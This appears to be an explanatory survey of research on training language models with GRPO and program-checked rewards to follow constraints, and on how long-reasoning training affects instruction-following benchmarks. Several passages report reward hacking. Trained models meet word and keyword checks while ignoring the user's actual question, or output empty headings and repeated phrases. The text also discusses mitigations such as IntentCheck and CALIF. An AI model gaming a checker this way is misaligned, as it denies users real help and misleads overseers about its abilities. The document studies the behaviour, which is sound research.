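The Tülu comparison also left out every prompt that none of the five models had answered correctly. This probably helps explain why the same DPO checkpoint scored 44.6 on IFBench after GRPO with the full training recipe, 14 points higher than in the comparison.

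### Choosing the constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. With partial credit, a longer list of constraints allows finer differences in score between the answers in a group, which could explain some of the benefit.

The variety of constraints in training also mattered. The team trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, as expected when training covers the whole test. IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval types, although a larger and more varied set was still better.

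Many constraints contain a number, and a model might learn only the numbers it practices. To check this, models were trained on constraints such as "at most N sentences" with N from 20 to 40, then tested with N from 1 to 20. They scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better.

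The team also left out whole categories of constraint. Removing either length rules or keyword rules lowered IFEval scores the most. Removing rules about capital letters or visible format had almost no effect, with scores as high as 89.7. For format, this could be because the model had little left to learn. Before this training, it already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints, but only 68.6% of the length constraints.

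With the full recipe, the gains on IFBench were also uneven:

| Type of IFBench constraint | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Individual words | 7.0 | 48.1 |

The IFBench gains are weaker evidence of general skill than they seem, because some IFTrain rules closely resemble IFBench rules. Both sets include a rule that requires a keyword at an exact position in a given sentence. Other IFTrain rules require one palindrome or forbid repeating any word, while similar IFBench rules require at least ten palindromes or limit how often a word may appear. Goldstein and colleagues therefore treat IFBench as similar to the training data for a model trained on IFTrain. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0, but its score fell from 39.2 to 37.4 on AdvancedIF, which uses a model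 to check responses against expert-written criteria.

### Starting from a base model or a finished assistant

A base model can also go straight into GRPO, without any instruction tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this with three families of model:

| Starting model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | none | 88.2 | none | 54.1 |
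| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | none | 87.8 | none | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 base | none | 70.4 | none | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The base models have no earlier scores because they lack a chat template. In each family, the finished assistant ended up slightly ahead on IFEval and the base model ended up ahead on IFBench. The Llama base model led by 9.5 points on IFBench, but the OLMo base model's 2-point lead is within sampling error.

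The difference on IFBench could come from the starting point, the reasoning or the longer responses, so these results do not show that instruction tuning and preference training are bad preparation. The base models used a template with an instruction to reason before answering, and each response could run to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup for the other models. A model that can draft an answer and count its words before committing to it has an advantage on rules such as "every third word must be in French".

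Changing the data can also close the gap. In one version of IFBench, the constraint arrives after the model has answered, and the team made similar conversations for training. Training on a mix of these and ordinary prompts raised the single-turn IFBench score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 45.9 to 54.8, about level with the base model, but lowered its IFEval score from 89.1 to 86.6.

A base model trained only in this way is a poor assistant. After this training, the Qwen2.5 base model won 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and solved 15.3% of grade-school mathematics problems. Yet its IFEval score of 87.8 was close to the 88.4 of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, so models with similar IFEval scores can differ greatly in usefulness.

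Earlier training still matters after GRPO, but less than before it. Tülu 3's instruction-tuned and DPO checkpoints were 8 points apart on IFEval before GRPO and 4 points apart after it.

### Answers that ignore the task

The checking program does not test whether an answer does what the user asked. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which a prompt asked one of their trained models how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The answer also had to have at least 972 words, include five particular words and highlight at least six sections. The model repeated the required words in bold and did not mention the flowers.

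Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The 12-point fall in Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score after this training probably reflects a milder form of it. The model kept most of its other abilities. For example, its score on grade-school mathematics fell only from 84.3 to 83.2.

Goldstein and colleagues tracked the change during training on IFTrain. After 180 updates, Qwen2.5-7B's reward had reached its maximum, and its median answer length had dropped from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 updates, the median was 18 words, and some answers consisted of section headings with no text under them or one phrase repeated many times.

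Yoon and colleagues trained Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint and four versions of Qwen3 on 95,373 of the original prompts. On average, the IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while a model judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Ratings fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model's answers passed the check both before and after training, so the drop was not only an unavoidable result of meeting harder constraints. Ratings fell most for constraints on individual words, the type on which Pyatkin and colleagues saw the largest gain.

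The training also lowered scores on other tests of complex instructions. On FollowBench, the Tülu checkpoint met every constraint on 65.3% of prompts before this training and 58.9% after it. The same training raised its ComplexBench score for format rules from 51.4 to 55.4. A developer who looked only at program-checked benchmarks would see a clear improvement.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraints

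Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model that Tülu 3's developers had trained on preferences. An answer that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if its preference score is above 7, roughly the average, and loses 0.5 points otherwise. An answer that meets no constraint gets no bonus.

| Training of the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
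| Constraint reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but erased more than half of the IFEval gain and about three quarters of the IFBench gain. This may be because the combined reward can favor an answer that breaks a constraint, as the averaged ratings in Tülu 3's preference data can. If each constraint is worth 1 point, a useless answer that meets all four earns $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$, while a good answer that breaks one earns $3 + 1 = 4$. The model with the combined reward also trained for only 1,100 updates, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

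Guo and colleagues made usefulness a condition for the reward instead of a bonus. Their IntentCheck uses another model to judge whether the answer does what the user wanted, and the reward is 1 only if the answer passes this judgment and every constraint check. For example, if a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, the word "title" in those brackets passes the program's check but fails IntentCheck.

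"Trip wires" are test instructions that invite such shortcuts; they measure reward hacking and are not used in training. When only programs set the reward, the model took the shortcut on as many as 65.7% of them. IntentCheck lowered the share from 14.5% to 7.6% in the main comparison. A model trained without IntentCheck scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0, but part of that higher score came from shortcuts, so it is hard to say how much real ability was lost by adding IntentCheck.

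A judge adds expense, because it has to read every answer during training. The alternative from Yoon and colleagues, called CALIF, uses only the model's own starting checkpoint. For a request $x$ and constraints $c$, the best answer $y$ maximizes

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer. The checking program checks the first term on the right, whether the answer meets the constraints. The reward omits the middle term, how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, plain constraint training lowered the average log-probability per token of replies from −1.5 to −5.9, raising perplexity from about 4.5 to 370.

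Simply rewarding plausible text fails as well, because repetition is very predictable. When the team tried it, answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and their rating fell from 4.0 to 1.9. CALIF therefore sets a range for each prompt. The starting checkpoint writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and the log-probabilities of these two answers under the plain request become the limits. If they are −1.6 and −1.0, the rewards for an answer that meets every constraint are:

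| Log-probability per token | Reward | Likely kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | 1.0 | a list of required words |
| −1.3 | 1.1 | an ordinary reply |
| −0.4 | 0 | one phrase repeated |

Even a bonus of 0.1 matters in GRPO, because GRPO compares answers only within a group. Once all the answers in a group pass the checks, their rewards differ only by the bonus. If two answers earn 1.1 and two earn 1.0, each reward is 0.05 from the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives advantages of +1 and −1.

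Across the five models, CALIF raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 34.6 and kept the rating at 4.6. Its IFBench gain was less than half that of plain constraint training, but the Tülu checkpoint's FollowBench score rose to 67.9 instead of falling. Strengthening the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model was a much worse compromise. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty large enough to preserve the rating limited the IFBench gain to less than a point, compared with 6.6 points for CALIF.

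### Constraints that no program can check

A program cannot check whether the council summary suits retired residents. Ren and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize such constraints without human labels. They had a model answer each instruction with and without a constraint, and labeled the answer written with the constraint a success and the other a failure. These labels can be wrong, since a clear summary written without the constraint may still suit retired residents, but they agreed closely with human rankings in a check.

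During reinforcement learning, the classifier scored the constraints that need judgment and programs scored the rest. The team also split each instruction into versions with one constraint, two constraints and so on, so that the model earned some reward early in training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 73.8 to 83.0 on IFEval and from 53.8 to 57.5 on FollowBench. On another model, removing either the programs or the versions with fewer constraints lowered the IFEval score by about 4 points.

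Other teams have a language model grade responses against a checklist for each prompt. The AdvancedIF paper (He et al.) reports that this raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its benchmark by 6.7 points. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B on checklists written by DeepSeek R1 and found a large gain on IFEval, although no program checked the constraints during training. Checking constraints with programs during training therefore helps but isn't necessary, even for constraints that programs can check.

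Surge AI trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its score rose by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and by 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. The training prompts were all single requests, yet the model got much better at following instructions from earlier turns. In one test, a user asked for answers of at most three sentences and, eight turns later, requested a full guide to photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in each of four attempts, and the trained model wrote three. Because Surge AI also supplied the AdvancedIF prompts, the MultiChallenge gain is the more independent evidence.

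Rewarding a model for the content of its answers as well as for meeting constraints does not guarantee gains across benchmarks. Goldstein and colleagues built training data in which a judge also checks what each section of a document says. After training on this data, Qwen2.5-7B did not start writing empty answers, and its score on their benchmark rose from 42.3 to 82.2. But it improved by less than a point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench.

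Recent recipes combine program checks with judgment in different ways. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses 14,000 prompts with two to six program-checked constraints, along with conversations that a model judges. The model might judge, for example, whether a menu avoids shellfish after the user has mentioned an allergy. *STAIF* (2026) uses preference training for constraints that need judgment and, in a separate stage, RLVR for those a program can check.

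### Instruction tuning as preparation for GRPO

Since GRPO learns only from answers that the model itself writes, its results depend on what earlier training has made likely. In February 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the form of instruction tuning can matter. Instead of weighting every token of a reference answer equally, their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token if the model would be unlikely to continue from it as the reference answer does. Token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens has the weight

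$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_\beta(y_j)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the answer, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it.

Suppose the last two tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under the model that wrote it, but have 0.6 and 0.4 under the model in training. The token before them would get a weight of about $(0.6/0.9) \times (0.4/0.8) = 0.33$. In practice the method limits each ratio, so only a longer stretch of unlikely text reduces the weight this far. The reasoning is that GRPO will rarely sample a continuation the model is unlikely to produce, so training on the token that leads to it is of little use.

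The team tested this on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model, with the same instruction data and the same GRPO training in both runs:

| Instruction tuning before GRPO | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 16.7 |
| PEAR | 57.7 | 29.6 |

The 20-point difference on IFEval is far too large to be sampling error. But it comes from a single small model, so the effect may be smaller for larger models. The team also did not report repeated runs or the scores before GRPO.

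The team's experiments on logic puzzles show why the missing scores would be useful. Across many ways of weighting tokens, the best model before GRPO was often not the best afterwards. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability gave the highest score before GRPO and the lowest after it. A developer who picked the instruction-tuned checkpoint with the best benchmark score could therefore end up with a worse finished model.

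## Qwen2.5 models trained for long reasoning

Developers also train models on mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with automatic checks, often with the same GRPO algorithm. The resulting reasoning models write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Several teams have built such models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the models differ widely in how well they follow constraints.

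*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the two main ways to train a model for long reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation. DeepSeek first trained its V3 base model with only GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding correct answers and the use of markers around the reasoning. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and its traces grew much longer. But R1-Zero was weak at tasks such as writing, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English. So for R1, DeepSeek added instruction tuning on both reasoning and other tasks, and later a reward for answers that people would prefer. It then made smaller models by distillation, fine-tuning them to imitate a larger model's output.

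### Five models with 32 billion parameters

Fu and colleagues built MathIF to test whether reasoning models still follow instructions while they solve math problems. Its 420 problems range from grade-school exercises to AIME questions, and its 15 types of constraint include word limits, a ban on commas and a fixed closing phrase. Five of the 23 models in the original test have 32 billion parameters and are based on Qwen2.5. Hard accuracy measures only whether an answer meets the constraints, so an answer with a wrong solution can still pass.

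| Model | Starting point | Reasoning training | Hard accuracy | Correct solutions, without constraints | Correct solutions, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | imitation of R1 | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | instruction tuning on programming contests | 36.0 | 59.3 | 54.5 |
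| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction tuning on 1,000 traces | 21.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | reinforcement learning only | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |

Only three of the five models started from the same base checkpoint. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the Qwen2.5-32B base as the starting point for R1-Distill and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and the model page for Qwen's *QwQ-32B* lists the same base. The s1 model started from the Instruct version of that base, which Qwen had already post-trained. OlympicCoder started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which had further pretraining on code, so it doesn't share the same base.

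Among the three models that share a base model, R1-Distill leads Open-Reasoner-Zero by 27 points, with a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. R1-Distill and QwQ are effectively tied.

Open-Reasoner-Zero seems to have mostly ignored the constraints, since adding them did not lower its mathematics score (last two columns). R1-Distill's score fell by 14 points, while QwQ's fell by only about 2, even though QwQ met nearly as many constraints. QwQ's result is evidence against the general trade-off that Fu and colleagues see between reasoning and following instructions. Added instructions can also lower the scores of non-reasoning models. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), they lowered the task scores of the reasoning model Qwen3-32B from 95.5% to about 91%, and those of the non-reasoning model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct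 from 92.6% to between 87% and 90%.

### Scores before and after reasoning training

MathIF's main results can't show whether reasoning training caused a loss, because they don't include Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fu and colleagues therefore also ran IFEval, with strict prompt-level scoring, on three reasoning models and the Instruct models from which they had been developed:

| Instruct model | IFEval | Reasoning model | IFEval |
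|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 90.4 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |

According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), s1's developers trained it on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. This training lowered its IFEval score by 23 points, far more than sampling error would explain.

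QwQ shows that the loss is not inevitable. Ren and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| CFBench | 59.0 | 68.0 |
| FollowBench | 65.1 | 62.2 |
| ComplexBench | 77.7 | 73.3 |
| MultiChallenge | 17.3 | 38.5 |

QwQ scores the same on IFEval, somewhat lower on two other benchmarks and much higher on the long conversations of MultiChallenge. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source model QwQ-32B matches DeepSeek-R1* describes how QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and programming and then with general reward models and rule-based checks. Alibaba (2025) says these general rewards improved instruction-following, but does not give scores from before the second phase.

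A smaller pair on MathIF, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, reverses the expected result. Both models come from the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base, but the reasoning model met every constraint on 26% of problems and the Instruct model on 9%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct specializes in mathematics, so it's a poor stand-in for a general assistant, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the model chosen for comparison.

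### Controlled runs on Qwen2.5

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 base models themselves. They had QwQ-32B solve about 40,000 mathematics problems and kept 18,000 traces that reached the right answer in at most 8,192 tokens. Each base model then went through instruction tuning on these traces, instruction tuning followed by GRPO, or GRPO alone. In a further version of GRPO alone, the model earned an extra 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF:

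| Base model | Before | Instruction tuning | Instruction tuning and GRPO | GRPO alone | GRPO with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |

The loss is clear only for Qwen2.5-7B. Instruction tuning on reasoning traces lowered its score by 8.1 points, and the standard error of this difference is

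$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1595 \times 0.8405}{420} + \frac{0.0786 \times 0.9214}{420}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points, so the drop is more than three and a half standard errors. The drop of 5.5 points after GRPO alone is a little over two. With the format reward the drop was only 1.4 points, well within sampling error. However, the difference between the two GRPO versions, 4.0 points, is also less than two standard errors, so the benefit of the format reward is uncertain. The reward also had a cost, lowering the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.4 to 24.8.

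For the other three models, the largest drop is 2.1 points, or nine problems out of 420, and the standard error is about 2 points. None of these drops is convincing by itself. The evidence of loss is somewhat clearer for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose soft accuracy fell from 27.3% to 20.4% after instruction tuning and GRPO. For the two mathematics models, even the drops in soft accuracy could be due to chance.

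These models may have had little instruction-following ability to lose. Most of the trained versions scored near 8%, which could be roughly how often a model meets a prompt's constraints by accident, for example when a short solution stays under a word limit. The experiment also started from base models, so it does not test how this training affects a model that already follows instructions well, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

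### Distance between the constraint and the answer

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning weakens a constraint's effect by putting more text between the constraint and the answer. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize council minutes without using commas. An ordinary model starts writing the summary immediately. A reasoning model might first write 3,000 tokens about which decisions matter most, so its summary would begin 3,000 tokens after the ban on commas.

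The first evidence is that models met fewer constraints on problems where they reasoned for longer. But harder problems also call for longer reasoning, so something else about hard problems could explain the result. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, met every constraint on 58% of grade-school problems and 27% of AIME problems. Very long traces might also have reached the test's 16,384-token limit before the model finished its answer.

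Three experiments changed the reasoning directly:

- Forced length. Whenever R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tried to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", which made it continue. As the number of additions rose from two to eight, soft accuracy on the grade-school problems fell steadily. The problems stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain this, but forced continuation may also have confused the model.
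- Capped length in training. The team gave the same model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy was 19.1%, and with 8,000 it was 14.3%. The model's average on mathematics benchmarks was 28.7 with the shorter limit and 39.8 with the longer one. The difference in hard accuracy is less than two standard errors, and the scores in between do not fall in order.
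- Repeated constraints. At the end of the reasoning, the software added "Wait" and stated the constraint again. This raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%.

The gain from repetition is the strongest of the three results, at more than four standard errors. It fits the distance explanation, but repeating the constraint also adds emphasis. A test that repeated the constraint before the reasoning began would help separate the effects of distance and emphasis. Repetition raised Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy only from 32.3% to 33.1%, which suggests that a reminder right before the answer helps little if the model has not learned to act on it.

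Much of the extra length may not be useful. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six R1-Distill models with Instruct models of the same sizes. The distilled models used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer, and the length of their reasoning traces matched how hard people find a problem less closely than the length of R1's traces did.

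### Attention to the constraint

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for the effect inside the models. They asked ordinary and reasoning models to think step by step before answering, and IFEval scores fell for 13 of the 14 models. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for instance, met 59.0% of constraints, down from 75.2%.

They then measured attention. When a model generates a token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If $C$ is the set of tokens in the prompt that state constraints and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the weight on token $j$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, the average attention to the constraints is

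$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Attention to the constraints, averaged over the tokens of the answer, was usually lower in answers written after reasoning than in answers written directly.

Some of this drop occurs because attention is divided among more tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 150-token prompt, each token would get a weight of $1/150 \approx 0.0067$. After 2,850 tokens of reasoning, each would get $1/3000 \approx 0.0003$, even though the model favors the constraint no less than before. It is more informative that the drop was larger when reasoning lowered the score than when it raised it, especially in the early and middle layers. The published comparisons cover only two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they show a correlation, not that lower attention caused the failures.

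The same study found almost no link between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance. For each prompt, Li and colleagues subtracted the score without reasoning from the score with it, which largely removes differences in difficulty between prompts. The correlation between this difference and reasoning length was between −0.18 and 0.15 for every model on both benchmarks, so length accounts for at most about 3% of the variation. If distance were the main cause of the loss, longer traces should have reduced compliance more. But the reasoning on IFEval prompts may have been too short to show this effect, since reasoning on mathematics problems often takes thousands of tokens.

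Li and colleagues read the answers and found more specific causes. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual word requirements. It tended to hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. In one example, a haiku in Italian met every constraint, but they counted it as a failure because the reasoning before it contained commas. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from how the answers were scored.

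The scores for distilled models in this study are also suspiciously low. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B met 30.9% of IFEval's constraints without the added request to reason, while Ren and colleagues measured 72.5% for the same model. Li and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next token, a setting that Qwen advises against for QwQ because it can cause endless repetition. Repetition could also have lowered the distilled models' scores.

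Larger models with broader post-training lost little accuracy in following instructions. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, and V3 scored only slightly higher, with 85.2% to R1's 83.3% on IFEval and 71.2% to 71.1% on ComplexBench. The researchers note that the two models also differ in other parts of their training.

### Reasoning data without constraints

A simpler explanation is that the training problems required only a correct solution. All 18,000 traces in Fu and colleagues' experiment answered mathematics problems, and a model could imitate them well while ignoring every request about format. Likewise, GRPO with a reward for correct answers does not reward the model for keeping to a word limit.

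Two models trained from the same base support this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.1% on MathIF after Fu and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics traces from QwQ. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base on long reasoning, as NVIDIA confirms on its page for the model, and the resulting R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 26.4%. Both models learned by imitation to reason at length, so long reasoning alone can't explain the 18-point gap. DeepSeek's data probably covered a wider range of tasks, as its training data for R1 did, but the two training sets must also have differed in size and other ways.

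Ren, He and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Beyond the Trade-off*. They wrote 1,361 instructions with one to seven constraints, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason through them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the traces. The model's strict IFEval score went from 71.5 to 71.9, and its loose score from 73.9 to 72.3. In contrast, s1 had lost 23 points after training on a similar number of traces that didn't focus on constraints. So learning to reason from examples doesn't have to lower IFEval scores.

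The evidence is inconclusive because the two models differ in size and learned from different teachers. The constraint traces also had to fit within 4,096 tokens, so the reasoning may have been too short for distance to matter. The FollowBench score still fell from 55.1 to 49.4, so the constraints in the training data did not fully prevent the decline.

Both explanations can be true. A model trained to reason only on mathematics may have a weak tendency to follow constraints, and a long trace may make it more likely to fail to apply them. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models that follow instructions well, and both had training that went beyond mathematics, which suggests that the data matter more than the length of the trace.

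### Restoring compliance

If missing practice is the cause, further training on constraints should help. Ren and colleagues tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the mixture of program checks and a small classifier that they also applied to Llama 3.1. The comparison with instruction tuning comes from their later paper:

| Further training | IFEval, loose | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
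| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Instruction tuning on a stronger model's answers | 62.7 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on constraints | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for meeting constraints raised its IFEval score by 10 points. Instruction tuning on examples with constraints hardly changed the score.

The repair reduced reasoning ability only slightly. Scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems fell from 51.2 to 49.9 and from 38.7 to 36.0, while the average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0. The team had included 6,430 mathematics and science problems in the training to protect these abilities. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between reasoning and following instructions.

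The repaired model still scores about 2 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval. But the two started from different base checkpoints, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the loss from reasoning training remains. Comparing the repaired model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct would keep the base the same.

Changes in trace length during this training do not fit the distance explanation well. Under the same reinforcement learning, the version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned from constraint traces gave much longer responses to instruction-following tasks as its rewards rose. Responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B grew at first and then became shorter, so less reasoning may have contributed to its improvement.

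Some fixes don't require changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues prompted models to check their reasoning and answer against every constraint and revise the answer if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.6% on IFEval without reasoning, 57.7% with ordinary reasoning, and 74.3% with this self-checking. On ComplexBench, however, self-checking lowered most models' scores. A more reliable method used a separate classifier to predict whether reasoning would help with a given prompt. This produced better scores than always reasoning for nearly every model, but each model needed its own classifier.

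Instructions can also constrain the reasoning itself. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a method that finds the first point where a trace breaks such an instruction, corrects that passage and trains only on the correction. This improved compliance more than imitating whole traces or using GRPO, and largely preserved other skills. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers is riskier. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that reasoning models can stop producing complete traces during later fine-tuning, even when their answers remain accurate. A developer who tried to restore compliance with ordinary instruction data could therefore lose the reasoning without seeing the loss in benchmark scores.

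### Newer reasoning models

Results from 2026 suggest that newer reasoning models do not generally show this loss. The best evidence comes from ComplexIF, where Qwen3.5 27B did much better with reasoning on than off. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from how the model used them. Reasoning gave it a chance to plan for several constraints and check a draft, and this evidently outweighed any harm from distance.

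*The Instruction Gap* (2026) compared models on business questions with long reference documents. GPT-5 broke far fewer instructions than two older reasoning models, o4-mini (812 violations) and DeepSeek R1 (1,061). The paper attributes this to better reasoning, but the models come from different developers and generations, so their base models or other parts of their training could explain it equally well.
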